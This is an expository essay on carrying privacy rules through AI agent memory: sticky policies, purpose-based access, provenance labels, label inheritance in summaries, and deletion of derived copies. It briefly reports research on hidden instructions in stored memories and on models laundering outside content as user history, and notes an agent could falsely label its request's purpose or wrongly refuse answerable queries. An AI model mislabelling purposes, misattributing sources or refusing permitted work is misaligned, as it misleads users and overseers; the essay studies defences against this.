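Suppose Ben answers that his news is only for Maya, and the assistant records this with the memory item. Maya's assistant and any other system that receives a copy of the item still have to enforce that limit when Ana asks about the autumn. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the early 2000s, mostly for customer databases and medical records. Some attached machine-readable rules, known as *sticky policies*, to the data. Others made the database check the purpose of each request.

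### From a promise to a lock

In 2002, Günter Karjoth, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner proposed that a customer's privacy preferences should travel with the customer's data, so that whoever held the data could still apply them. Pearson and Casassa Mont (2011), in *Sticky Policies*, credit them with the idea but note that they suggested no strong way to keep the preferences attached to the data. A company could easily remove the preferences and keep the data.

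Siani Pearson and Marco Casassa Mont, researchers at HP Labs in Bristol, added encryption. *Towards Accountable Management of Privacy and Identity Information* (Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall, 2003) describes the intended enforcement as "strong but not impregnable". The recipient gets encrypted data and has to ask a *trust authority* for the key. The trust authority could be a consumer organisation or a program the user controls.

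### The protocol, message by message

Suppose Maya's assistant sends her list of medicines to an online pharmacy that checks for drug interactions. Under her policy, the pharmacy may use the list only for this check, must delete it after 30 days and may not pass it on.

In the notation below, Enc(k, x) is x encrypted with key k, Sig(k, x) is a digital signature on x, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The hash h(x) is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters x. Each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that party, and a private key that only the party holds. The 2011 version of the protocol has five steps:

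1. **Policy.** Maya's software creates the policy and a random key K. She chooses from a menu of rules that the pharmacy supports, because software could not reliably interpret rules in her own words.
2. **Maya to the pharmacy.** Her software puts the key and the policy's hash into an envelope that only the trust authority can open, E = Enc(Pub_TA, K ‖ h(Policy)). It then sends the pharmacy four things: Policy, E, Sig(Priv_Maya, E) and Enc(K, medicines).
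3. **Pharmacy to the trust authority.** The pharmacy forwards the policy, the envelope and the signature. It can keep the encrypted list.
4. **Checks.** The authority opens the envelope, verifies the signature and compares the hash with the policy. It then decides whether the pharmacy qualifies. It may demand a signed promise to obey the policy, consult a blacklist or test the pharmacy's software remotely. It logs the request and any promises.
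5. **Trust authority to the pharmacy.** If the checks succeed, the authority sends Enc(Pub_pharmacy, K ‖ h(Policy)). The pharmacy recovers K, checks the hash again and decrypts the list.

If the pharmacy changed "delete after 30 days" to "keep indefinitely", the hash would no longer match. The pharmacy also could not make a new envelope for the looser policy, because it would need K to put inside and Maya's private key to sign it. The signature covers the envelope but not the encrypted list, so the encryption method determines whether someone could damage the list unnoticed.

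Once the pharmacy decrypts the list, it holds ordinary text. Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledge that decryption breaks the binding and that the recipient can then act against the policy. The log would record that the pharmacy promised to delete the list, but not whether it did. They consider protecting data after release with a special operating system, but conclude that the available options scale poorly or assume too much about the recipient's computers.

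In one variation, Maya's software splits K into m shares, any l of which are enough to rebuild it. She then doesn't have to trust any single authority completely, and the pharmacy can still get the key when an authority is offline. To let people withdraw consent, the EnCoRe research project added a registry of where each person's data had gone. The system used the registry to send changed preferences to the recipients, but it still relied on them to act on the changes.

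### Checking the purpose of each request

A database that one company controls can check requests itself, without an outside authority. Ordinary access control checks once, before access, whether a person or program may perform an action such as reading a record. *Usage control* keeps checking while the data is in use and can withdraw permission. According to van Binsbergen and colleagues, usage control systems don't address the purpose of processing, so a rule that lets the assistant read Maya's health facts would apply whether it was helping with her knee or her rent.

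*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed making databases responsible for the privacy of the data they manage, inspired by the oath doctors take. eWeek's *IBM at Work on Hippocratic Database* lists some of the ten principles behind the design, including purpose specification, consent and limited use. Such a database stores the permitted purposes with the data, and every query must include its purpose. The database then leaves out the records of people who have not agreed to that purpose.

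A flat list of purposes soon becomes unmanageable. Ji-Won Byun, Ninghui Li and their colleagues therefore arranged purposes in a tree, from general to specific. Here is a small one for Maya's assistant:

```
Any purpose
├── Answering Maya
│   ├── Medicine safety
│   │   ├── Drug interactions
│   │   └── Painkiller advice
│   └── Leisure
├── Writing to other people
│   ├── Landlord
│   └── Group chat
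└── Company purposes
    ├── Model training
    └── Advertising
```

Each item has a set of allowed purposes A and a set of prohibited purposes P. The database grants a request with purpose a if

a ∈ A↓ and a ∉ P↕

A↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. P↕ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them.

For the fact that Maya takes lithium, A could be {Medicine safety} and P could be {Writing to other people, Company purposes}. The agent could then use the fact when giving painkiller advice, which falls under medicine safety, but not when writing the letter to her landlord.

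The prohibited set matters more for harmless facts. For the fact "Maya has taken up running", Maya might allow any purpose but prohibit advertising. The company could then use the fact to train a model but not to choose adverts. The database would also refuse a request that gave only "company purposes" as its reason, because that could include advertising.

In this tree, labelling the lithium "drug interactions" instead of "medicine safety" would block the ibuprofen warning. Some requests also belong in two places, such as a message asking Maya's pharmacist about ibuprofen, which concerns medicine safety and is addressed to someone else. Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe a later design that replaces the tree with a graph, in which a purpose can have several parents. If the rule above applied to that graph, the prohibition would take precedence and the assistant would need Maya's approval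 to send the message.

All of this depends on the stated purpose being true. The Enterprise Privacy Authorization Language (EPAL), a language for companies' internal privacy rules, relies on the application to validate the purpose. If an assistant labelled its request "medicine safety" while writing to the landlord, it would still receive the information about lithium.

### What it means to act for a purpose

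To detect a false label, an auditor needs a definition of what it means to act for a purpose. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Michael Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing argued that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. The action doesn't have to succeed, so a doctor who orders a scan that reveals nothing has still ordered it for diagnosis.

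They modelled planning as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices with uncertain results. It consists of possible situations s, available actions a, the probability of each result, and a score rₚ(s, a) for how much an action contributes to purpose p. A strategy σ selects an action in every situation, and its value is the expected total of the scores, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

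Vₚ(σ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₚ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

An auditor finds the strategies with the highest value and excludes those with redundant steps. If none of the remaining strategies could have produced the logged actions, the agent was not acting only for purpose p.

Suppose the auditor sees in the log that the assistant looked up Maya's medicines under the label "medicine safety" and then emailed her landlord about them. No best plan for checking her medicines includes that email, so it is a violation. The rule against redundant steps also lets the auditor catch an assistant that reads her chats with Ben while checking ibuprofen, since the chats contribute nothing to the check.

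But a log can disprove a stated purpose more easily than it can prove one. If Maya asked about her knee and her rent on the same afternoon, looking up her medicines fits the innocent explanation even if the software also used the result in the letter. The auditor also has to list and score the possible actions in advance, which is realistic for a hospital procedure but much harder for an assistant that accepts any request. A clumsy assistant could also fail the audit, because its behaviour is compared with the best possible plan.

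### Why sticky policies remained rare

By 2007, sticky policies had made little headway in business. A few years earlier, an HP Labs researcher had proposed that companies store people's preferences and handling rules with their identity data. *Identity = Data + Policies*, the researcher's 2007 post, reported that commercial identity management had changed little since then.

One reason is that recipients have to do much of the work in a system that restricts them. Pearson and Casassa Mont call deployment "reasonably straightforward", but every recipient has to process the packaged policies, contact the trust authority and sign promises. A pharmacy that can get the same list in a plain email has little reason to do this. Pearson and Casassa Mont expected the method to suit services where the extra protection justifies the expense, or companies willing to encourage their partners to use it.

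The companies would also have to agree on a language for the rules. In *Privacy Languages*, Zhao, Binns and colleagues (2016) identified 18 candidates and reviewed ten suited to expressing privacy policies or preferences. Some used web data formats, while others were based on formal logic or programming languages, and they hardly worked together. Most of the software for them consisted of stand-alone prototypes.

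The most promising language was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the W3C made an official recommendation in 2002. A website published its practices in machine-readable form, and the visitor's browser compared them with the visitor's preferences. P3P itself could not enforce anything, although eWeek reported that IBM had a prototype Hippocratic database that checked whether practices matched preferences. Zhao and colleagues say P3P arguably failed, citing the closure of its working group and studies that found few organisations had adopted it. Even leading service providers published bogus declarations, which made tools that relied on them less useful.

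Languages for access control inside organisations were more widely adopted. Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe two, XACML and ODRL, as frequently used standards. An organisation can use such a language without competitors or customers having to learn it, because it writes its own rules and runs the software that applies them.

Getting users to specify their preferences was another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues found the privacy languages either too complicated for ordinary people or too simple to express their varied preferences, and concluded that it was impractical to expect users to enter detailed settings. A menu like the pharmacy's is easier to use, but it contains only rules the pharmacy is willing to accept.

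Privacy Patterns' *Sticky Policies*, an entry in a catalogue of privacy designs, adds that policies increase the size of the data, may not work with existing systems and are hard to update once copies have spread. The extra size would be noticeable in agent memory, where a policy could easily be longer than a memory such as "Ben is leaving his job". Updates matter more, because every copy of Ben's news should lose its restriction if he announces his departure.

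### Purpose limits inside Meta

Meta has attached purpose rules to data on a very large scale, but only within its own systems. Meta (2024) explains that it used to rely on checks at individual points, such as a condition in a program or a list of who could read a dataset. A program with permission to read one table could copy the data into a table without the restriction. To prevent this, engineers had to keep data for different purposes in separate places and audit their code repeatedly. This became unworkable once the requirements covered dozens of systems.

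Meta's replacement, Policy Zones, follows the data as it moves. The company illustrates it with a rule that banana data may be used for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. Engineers label the banana database. When a web request loads data from it, the software reports a violation, because the request has no label showing its purpose. The engineers then give the request the same label as the database, which creates a zone around the request. The software now reports that the request also writes banana data to two logs. The engineers label one log and stop the data from reaching the other. Once they have fixed every violation, they turn on enforcement, and the software blocks any later attempt to write banana data outside the zone.

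Meta (2025) describes the version for its data warehouse. Before a query runs, software analyses the query's text to determine which tables it reads and writes. A service then compares the query's purpose with the labels on those tables. If the data flow is allowed, the service issues a cryptographically signed token, which a second service checks before opening the tables. Derived data must be at least as restricted as its sources. The system controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day.

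Meta had to simplify its rules because engineers struggled to understand why the software had blocked something. It replaced its first policy language, which could express intricate conditions, with flat labels such as MESSAGING_DATA. It also moved most exceptions into a separate process called reclassification, which lets a label stop spreading when the sensitive information is gone. In the talk *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Marsala (2025) lists three early approaches that had to be redesigned: passing policies automatically from service to service, using one policy for every requirement, and running all checks at a single point.

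Integration took years, and a single requirement could occupy hundreds or thousands of engineers. Meta (2025) reported spending more than $8 billion since 2019 on its whole privacy programme, which covers far more than Policy Zones.

More recent accounts deal with AI. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) uses the company's AI glasses as its example. When an app calls a language model, the system records the model version, the input and the output. A training job on protected data starts only if every dataset it uses is permitted for that purpose.

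The labels also have to be right. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age", which might hold a person's age or how long a temporary file should last. Fixed rules classify about 85% of cases within milliseconds. A language model handles the other 15%, using roughly 400 times as much computation. The software hides any existing privacy label from the model so that the model can't copy it, and people review new rules that could change how data is protected. Memory items are free text and rarely come from a field with a known meaning, so an assistant would probably need the language model more often.

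These are Meta's own accounts, and the figures count datasets and checks, not misuses prevented. Policy Zones enforce whatever purposes the company has configured, whether or not a court would accept them. The software can't always follow data through programs written in general-purpose languages, so Meta still keeps some of that processing separate. But the accounts show that purpose labels can work at this scale when one organisation controls the systems involved.

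### What carries over to agent memory

The developer of an assistant is in a similar position to Meta. The developer controls the store, the extraction software and how the prompt is assembled, so it can label the record of Maya's lithium "medicine safety" and enforce that label without another company's cooperation.

But Meta's software can read a database query and work out which inputs affect which outputs. This can't be done with the same certainty for a language model, because any fact in the prompt may influence any sentence of the answer, even with a policy printed beside it. Encryption doesn't solve this, because the software has to decrypt the fact before the model can use it. The software therefore has to apply the policy either before it builds the prompt or to whatever leaves the agent afterwards.

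For the earlier point, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose that databases enforce rules on data flows themselves, whatever query an agent writes. One of their policies protects agents from hidden instructions in stored text. It drops every row of a result unless all the rows that contributed to it have been marked as safe. A memory store could use a rule of the same form, here with an invented field:

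```
POLICY OVER memories
CONSTRAINT bool_and(allowed_for_landlord)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The function "bool_and" returns true only if the field is true for every contributing memory, so the database would remove the lithium memory, and any results that combined it with something else, before they reached the model. The system enforces policies by rewriting the agent's query. In early tests on a standard set of database queries, this rewriting added almost no time to most queries and was much faster than recording each result's full provenance.

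Summers and colleagues note that this approach doesn't yet cover tasks with several steps and outside tools. It also requires the purpose of the current request as input, in this case writing a letter to the landlord. Conventional software should supply that purpose, for example from the address field, because a model drafting the letter could label its own request wrongly.

Filtering the store is too late if Maya discussed her medicines earlier in the same conversation, because the prompt already mentions lithium. The software could then apply Meta's rule for derived data and restrict everything the model writes as tightly as the information about lithium. It would hold the letter until Maya approved it, or have the model write a new one from a prompt that doesn't mention lithium. This is safe but crude, because it would also hold a letter that never mentioned her health.

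In a talk from Meta, *Data Governance in the World of Agents*, Mangtani (2026) warns that agents leave sensitive information in logs, tool outputs, records of their steps, and embeddings (lists of numbers used to search by meaning). A developer who checks only emails would miss copies of the lithium information in all of these.

Encrypted sticky policies are still useful when a fact goes to another organisation's software, as with the pharmacy. In principle, Maya's phone could also act as the trust authority for her own memories and log each request for a key. But the assistant would first have to find the right memory, and a searchable index of embeddings could reveal some of what the encryption is meant to hide. Even a perfect sticky policy would not help with the letter, because the landlord reads it as an ordinary email, so the assistant has to apply Maya's terms before it sends anything.

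## Carrying the rules through summaries, merges and inferences

Consolidation can merge the facts about Maya's lithium, her running and her late rent into one sentence, "Maya is a keen runner who is dealing with a mental health condition and money problems". Each of the three facts has its own record and rules, but if the software saves the sentence as an ordinary new item, that item has no recorded speaker, purpose or audience. The assistant could then put that sentence in the letter to her landlord without breaking any recorded rule.

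Sharing context is easiest to lose at this stage, because one sentence replaces several records and its wording doesn't show where the information came from. Ding and colleagues include "scope non-expansion" among the properties that stored information should keep throughout its life, but a summary can only keep this property if it has labels that record its scope.

The rewriting can also change who seems to have said something. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this *provenance laundering* in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. They had several language models write memories from simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and 95.8% to 100% of the memories presented outside material as the user's history, workflow or confirmation. The instructions didn't ask the models to keep track of sources, so these rates describe consolidation that makes no deliberate effort to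 preserve them. The study is about attackers, but the same kind of rewriting could turn Ana's rumour about Ben into something Ben said himself.

### Which sources a fact depends on

To apply the sources' rules to a new item, the software has to know which sources the item depends on. Database researchers have a precise notation for this. Suppose the store holds "Ben will be free in the autumn", and three remarks support it:

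- x: Ben says privately that he is leaving his job.
- y: Ben says in the group chat that he won't start any new job before January.
- z: Ben says in the group chat that he will have plenty of time from September.

Suppose a fact follows from sources x and y together, or from source z alone. Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan introduced *why-provenance*, which records this as {{x, y}, {z}}. Each inner set contains sources that together are enough to derive the fact.

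Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen expressed the idea in algebra in 2007. *Query By Provenance* (2016) explains that multiplication represents using sources together, and addition represents alternative ways to reach the same result. The fact about Ben becomes x·y + z. The values and the two operations form a *semiring*, which means they follow familiar laws of arithmetic, such as x·(y + z) = x·y + x·z, but needn't allow subtraction or division.

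The same expression can give different information about a result, depending on what replaces the letters. In an example from *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023), the database contains x twice, y three times and z four times, so the result appears 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 times. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) mentions another use, computing the security clearance a reader needs for a result.

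For audiences, multiplication becomes intersection and addition becomes union. Let x have the audience {Maya, Ben}, and let y and z have the audience {Maya, Ben, Ana}. Then the audience of the derived fact is

(Aₓ ∩ A_y) ∪ A_z = {Maya, Ben} ∪ {Maya, Ben, Ana} = {Maya, Ben, Ana}

Ana may see it, which is right, because she read z herself. Without z, only Maya and Ben could see it.

Many systems would store only a list of the sources, {x, y, z}. The list doesn't show that z is sufficient alone, so software that errs on the side of caution has to treat the fact as needing all three. It would then hide from Ana something Ben had told her. Memory systems usually have this problem, because a language model writes the sentence and there is no query to show how it combined the sources.

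### Inheriting the restrictions of every source

*Information-flow control* methods label data and limit where it can go as software processes it. Under the standard rule, which Meta also applies, a derived item inherits the restrictions of all its sources. If Maya and Ana may see one source, and Maya and Ben may see another, only Maya may see a summary of both.

Purposes work the same way. A derived item allows only the purposes that all its sources allow, and it prohibits any purpose that any source prohibits. Suppose the lithium remark allows only "medicine safety" and the remark about rent allows only "landlord". The sentence that merges them has no permitted purpose, so the assistant could not use it to warn Maya about ibuprofen or to write to her landlord. If the software had kept the separate items, the assistant could still use each one for its own task.

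Recent agent systems apply the rule across sessions. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, stores a label with each file, so a later session that reads the file also receives its restrictions. Each label covers an entire file, so a single private line restricts everything else in it.

*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that store results between requests, also labels decisions. If the agent takes an action only because of confidential data, the action inherits the data's restrictions. A schedule that hints at Ben's news by showing him free on weekdays would then be as restricted as the news.

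When a summary inherits the restrictions of all its sources, its permitted uses shrink quickly as the number of sources grows. If each of n sources permits a use with probability p, independently of the others, the summary permits it with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.9, that is about 35% for ten sources and about 12% for twenty.

Real permissions are rarely independent. The summary remains usable 90% of the time if all ten sources forbid use in the same situations, but is never usable if each forbids it in different situations from the others. The loss therefore depends on what the software merges. Ten remarks from one group chat usually share an audience, so summarising them loses few permitted uses, while a profile of Maya drawn from all her conversations would have almost none left.

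### Four ways to handle a derived memory

Liu allows four treatments of a derived item, so that software doesn't have to choose between an over-restricted summary and an unrestricted one.

| Treatment | When it fits | Resulting audience | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | The sources can stay separate | One item for each source audience | One summary of the assistant's chats with Ana and another of its chats with Ben |
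| Intersection | The item makes sense only as a whole | Everyone who belongs to all the source audiences | "Ben is free in the weeks when Ana needs help", for Maya only |
| Declassification | Someone with the authority to do so approves wider use of this item | The original audience, plus one recorded grant | Ben lets Ana see his news |
| Suppression | The record of sources is incomplete, or the software can reach a source only through a grant | None | A summary that includes an unsourced rumour |

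Partition is the best default for routine summaries. It loses connections between conversations, but the assistant can still make them when it is alone with Maya and can read both summaries. Intersection suits conclusions that are worth storing but can't be split. It always leaves at least one person in the audience, because Liu's rules include the owner, here Maya, in every audience.

*Declassification* is a deliberate, recorded decision to let information flow more widely than its label allows. Liu requires an authenticated decision about one particular item, so neither a model nor the text of a memory can issue one. Ben should decide whether his news can be shared more widely.

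Derived items don't inherit grants. Suppose Ben lets Ana see his news, and the assistant uses it to write a plan for the autumn. If the plan inherited the grant, Ana could still read it after Ben changed his mind. The software therefore looks only at the sources' original audiences. For an item d derived from a set of sources S,

Aud(d) = ⋂ Aud(s) over all s in S, so Aud(d) ⊆ Aud(s) for every source s

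Anyone who may see d could therefore already see each of its sources without a grant. Separate grants also don't combine. If Ben approves raising the news in one chat with Ana and in another with a colleague, the assistant still can't raise it in a chat that includes both.

In eight matched test cases, intersection kept the derived item available every time, while a policy of suppressing all mixed items never did. These cases show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would help. Liu also built the rules into an existing agent. One scenario tested a complete intersection, and the agent wrongly declined to answer in all five attempts. Even when a correct label makes an item available, the system still has to find it and use it.

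### Keeping the links intact

Inheritance works only if the links to the sources survive. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory store built to protect those links. Each entry lists its parents, the entries that were in the prompt when the model wrote it. A digital signature covers the text, the label and the list of parents. An append-only log holds a fingerprint of every entry, so nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed.

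A memory system needs to record the sources each memory was derived from, as well as who signed it. In one test, an agent summarised an outside company's document in one session and read only the summary in the next. A system that checked only signatures treated the summary as trusted because an authorised account had written it. MemLineage kept the link to the document, so the summary stayed marked as external.

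Ouyang and Hou designed the system against attackers, so its labels are trust levels from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). Each link from a parent p to a child c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much p influenced c. The child takes the worst label among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

An untrusted label at the start of a chain reaches the end if every link exceeds the threshold, because each step passes on a label at least as bad as the one before. A developer could carry audiences through the same graph by intersecting the parents' audiences instead of taking the maximum of their labels.

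The guarantee depends on the weights. The simplest method gives everything in the prompt a weight of 1, which keeps every label but is too restrictive. A second method uses another language model to score each parent's influence. A third takes the scores from the model's attention values, which requires access to the model's internals.

Scores below 1 let irrelevant parents drop out, but relevant ones can too. In one simulation, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each new summary, so the fifth link had a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the label through four summaries and lose it at the fifth, while a threshold of 0.1 would still keep it at the fifth.

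By default, MemLineage treats an entry as trusted if none of its parents exceeds the threshold, although a deployment can reverse this. For private information, the default should be to treat such an entry as untrusted. Otherwise, a summary of Ben's news could become visible to everyone if a scoring model gives its source too low a score.

Xu and colleagues label individual claims within a memory. Each claim gets no more authority than its least trusted supporting source, so one doubtful source doesn't lower the authority of an unrelated claim in the same paragraph. If the same approach were applied to audiences, the assistant could use "Maya is a keen runner" from the merged sentence without using the rest. Only the platform can write to the label fields, so including the words "user-confirmed" in a summary doesn't raise its authority.

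### Labels over a long run

Labels also accumulate while an agent works. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, analyse a label with two parts, a set of permitted readers R and a trust level t. Each item that the agent reads contributes its own readers Aᵢ and trust level rᵢ. After n items, the label is

(R₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ, min{t₀, r₁, …, rₙ})

Everything the agent has read therefore reduces to a single pair, regardless of the order in which it was read. Further reading can tighten this label but never loosen it. Each tightening removes at least one reader or lowers the trust level by at least one step, so with |U| people and |T| trust levels, the label can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times. For four people and two trust levels, the limit is five.

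One private item is enough to block most messages. Once an agent has read a fact that only Maya may see, it can't send anything to anyone else for the rest of the run without special permission. Any memory it writes afterwards is also labelled as visible only to Maya. An overnight job that read Maya's entire store in one run would therefore label everything it wrote that way.

APPA addresses this by reading restricted material in a separate branch. The branch starts with the main run's label, so earlier restrictions still apply. It can return an answer in a form the main run fixed beforehand, such as a number or a choice from a list. If Maya asks an agent to order something for her knee, a branch could read her medicines and return only "no" for ibuprofen, without passing the word "lithium" to the main run.

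A shop that saw that "no" could still guess at a medical reason. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that checking an answer's form doesn't make it safe to release. Whoever deploys the system has to decide which answers may leave a branch with a looser label.

An agent completes many more tasks when it can recover from a blocked action. In 20 simulated corporate workflows, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs with APPA. Completion fell to 56.5% without branches and to 35.0% without suggested ways around a blocked action. No attack succeeded in any version. The workflows involved ledgers and approvals, so the percentages may not carry over to personal memory, but developers would be tempted to turn the labels off if an assistant failed most of its tasks.

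### Tracking influence through a language model

Labels would restrict much less if software could tell which inputs had affected an output, but this is hard even for databases. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) shows that no program can always compute the smallest set of inputs on which a query's result depends, even for a basic query language, so it develops ways to approximate that set.

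Labels are harder still to track through a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls this an open problem. For now, software can only assume that an output carries the labels of all its inputs. This causes "label explosion", in which every item ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful.

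*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced a response, then has the model write the response again from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the original and can have a less restrictive label. Rewriting matters because it prevents the model from copying anything from the omitted messages. The content of the omitted messages can still affect which messages the method selects, so some influence may remain.

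*GIF* (2026) instead measures a passage's influence by slightly changing the numbers that represent it in the prompt and seeing how much the model's output probabilities shift. If they barely shift, the passage passes on little information, so its label might not need to carry over. Another possibility, raised in the position paper, is to explain the model's internal workings well enough to track labels through them.

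The amount of information that leaks is a poor guide to the harm it does. Whether Ben is leaving his job is a yes-or-no fact, and one phrase in a schedule can reveal it. A threshold that ignores small influences could let this kind of secret through.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by never mixing the sources. If the software summarises the assistant's chats with Ana in one model call and its chats with Ben in another, each summary can depend only on that person's chats. This is another use of partition, and developers don't need to understand how the model works to rely on it.

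### Facts that nobody disclosed

Suppose the assistant guesses from Maya's remark about lithium that she has bipolar disorder, and stores the guess. Under the inheritance rule, the guess has at least the same restrictions as the remark. The software should also classify the guess by its content, here a diagnosis, and apply whichever restrictions are tighter.

The inheritance rule fails when harmless facts combine into a sensitive one. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract that names a firm, a filing that names the firm's owner, and dinner records that name the owner's spouse. Together, these records connect the spouse to the contract. If everyone may see each record, the intersection of the records' audiences is also everyone, so the rule does not limit who may see the conclusion.

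Not storing inferences wouldn't solve this, because a model can infer the diagnosis again whenever "lithium" is in the prompt, and can connect the spouse to the contract whenever all three records are. The software therefore has to control which facts the model receives together, as well as which conclusions are stored.

### What remains after deletion

Derived copies also matter when someone wants a fact removed, whether they ask the assistant or invoke the GDPR's right to erasure. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in chat histories, let the system summarise the histories, and asked for the codes after deletion.

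In a store that kept only the raw messages, deleting the text worked completely. One model revealed the codes in 79% of tests before deletion and in none afterwards. When the store had a second tier of key-fact summaries, deleting only the raw text made no measurable difference, and the codes remained recoverable in about 20% of tests. This figure was low only because the summaries had left out most of the codes. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned text reduced it to zero, as did purging the code from every tier or replacing it with a marker. The deletion tests covered only 50 histories and counted only exact copies of the codes, so a paraphrased fact about someone's health could be harder to remove.

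*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used summaries that copied the original text word for word. After the source was deleted, a single question recovered the secret it contained in about two thirds of cases, while an otherwise identical agent that had never received the secret never produced it. Even when only the secret's three parts remained in separate records, along with a rule for joining them, models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases.

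In the settings Saleh and colleagues tested, deleting or rebuilding every summary that listed the deleted record as a source stopped all recovery. They describe this as an ideal case because their list of sources was complete. Rebuilding is better than deletion for mixed summaries. If Maya deletes her remark about lithium, the software can write a new summary from her remarks about running and rent instead of losing all three.

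Even perfect links can't find messages that imply a fact but weren't derived from it. *MemCut* tests this with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. For each secret, the designers wrote ordinary messages that together reveal it, and recorded every minimal combination that is enough to infer it. This is a new use of why-provenance. To forget a secret, the system must delete every message that states it and at least one message from each combination. If the combinations are {x, y} and {z}, the system must delete z and either x or y.

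After the system deleted the messages that stated each secret and everything derived from them, a model given the remaining evidence could still identify 85% to 99% of the secrets. The assistant's search found them less often, so the assistant could appear to have forgotten a secret that could still be identified from its store. In one store, the success rate of the assistant's search fell from over 90% to under 61%, while a model given the remaining evidence could still identify at least 96% of the secrets.

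Zhang, Cao and colleagues then let a language model choose ten more messages to delete from twenty candidates. The remaining messages still revealed 39% to 76% of the secrets. Five well-chosen deletions or fewer would have been enough to protect each secret, but the search often left the right messages out of the candidates. In the simplest store, about 70% of the secrets that depended on a chain of different people or firms could still be inferred, because the messages in such a chain shared little wording with the request. The designers made sure that the clues were sufficient, so these percentages don't show how often real conversations contain enough clues to reveal a secret.

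For Maya, such a trail might be a reminder about blood tests, a question about mood and a note to avoid ibuprofen. Software can't safely delete everything that might be a clue, but it can show her the likely ones and let her choose which to delete. It should also tell her that once the lithium entry and the note are gone, it can no longer warn her about ibuprofen.

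## Checking a memory before it is used

Even if every item in Maya's memory, including the summaries, has a correct label, the labels protect nobody until software acts on them. The software can check the labels before it searches the store, after the search but before it assembles the prompt, or when the agent is about to reply or send something.

| Place of the check | What it can guarantee | What it can't do |
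|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval | The model never receives a forbidden item from memory, and forbidden items take up no places in the search results | Catch a fact from earlier in the same conversation, or a recipient whom the agent chooses later |
| Before the prompt is assembled | The model never receives a forbidden item from memory | Recover permitted items that forbidden ones pushed out of the search results |
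| On output | Nothing leaves the agent unchecked, wherever the model got it | Undo what the model has read, or reliably recognise a fact in new wording |

If the model reads Ben's news, its output can reveal the news to Ana without stating it. The schedule that shows Ben free on weekdays is an example, and an output check could easily miss the hint. Keeping the news out of the prompt prevents the schedule from depending on it.

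### The audience rule

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposed a test that ordinary code can run before the model receives anything. Let V(C) be the viewers in the current turn C of a conversation. Let Aud(m) be the audience of a memory item m, meaning the people who were present when somebody disclosed it. The assistant may use m only if

V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

Under this rule, every current viewer must already belong to the item's audience. Because the assistant acts for Maya, she counts as a viewer of every conversation and belongs to every audience. The table applies the rule to Ben's news (audience {Maya, Ben}) and Maya's lithium (audience {Maya}).

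| Conversation | Viewers | Ben's news | Maya's lithium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya alone | {Maya} | Admit | Admit |
| Ben's one-to-one chat | {Maya, Ben} | Admit | Exclude |
| Ana's one-to-one chat | {Maya, Ana} | Exclude | Exclude |
| The group chat | {Maya, Ben, Ana} | Exclude | Exclude |

Under this rule, no memory reaches anyone outside its audience. If the rule admits m and p is any viewer, then p ∈ V(C) ⊆ Aud(m), so p was already in the audience. Liu calls this property *one-way confinement*.

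Adding viewers can only reduce what the assistant may use. If V(C₁) ⊆ V(C₂), then any item that passes in C₂ also passes in C₁. The assistant can therefore bring up something Ben said in the group chat when it talks to him one-to-one, which would be impossible if it kept a separate memory for each conversation. If Ben later tells the group that he is leaving, the assistant stores a new item that all three of them may see.

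The rule doesn't account for what people learn elsewhere. If Ben tells Ana over coffee, the assistant still won't mention it. If a fourth friend joins the group chat, the assistant can no longer use memories of what the other three discussed there, because the newcomer wasn't present. Liu accepts this overblocking because software that guessed who already knows a secret would sometimes be wrong.

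If the platform can't determine who is present, for example because its participant records conflict, the rule fails closed by setting V(C) to everyone, including anonymous strangers. The assistant can then use only public items from memory, because no other items have an audience that wide. It also doesn't store a new fact if it can't determine who was present when the fact was shared.

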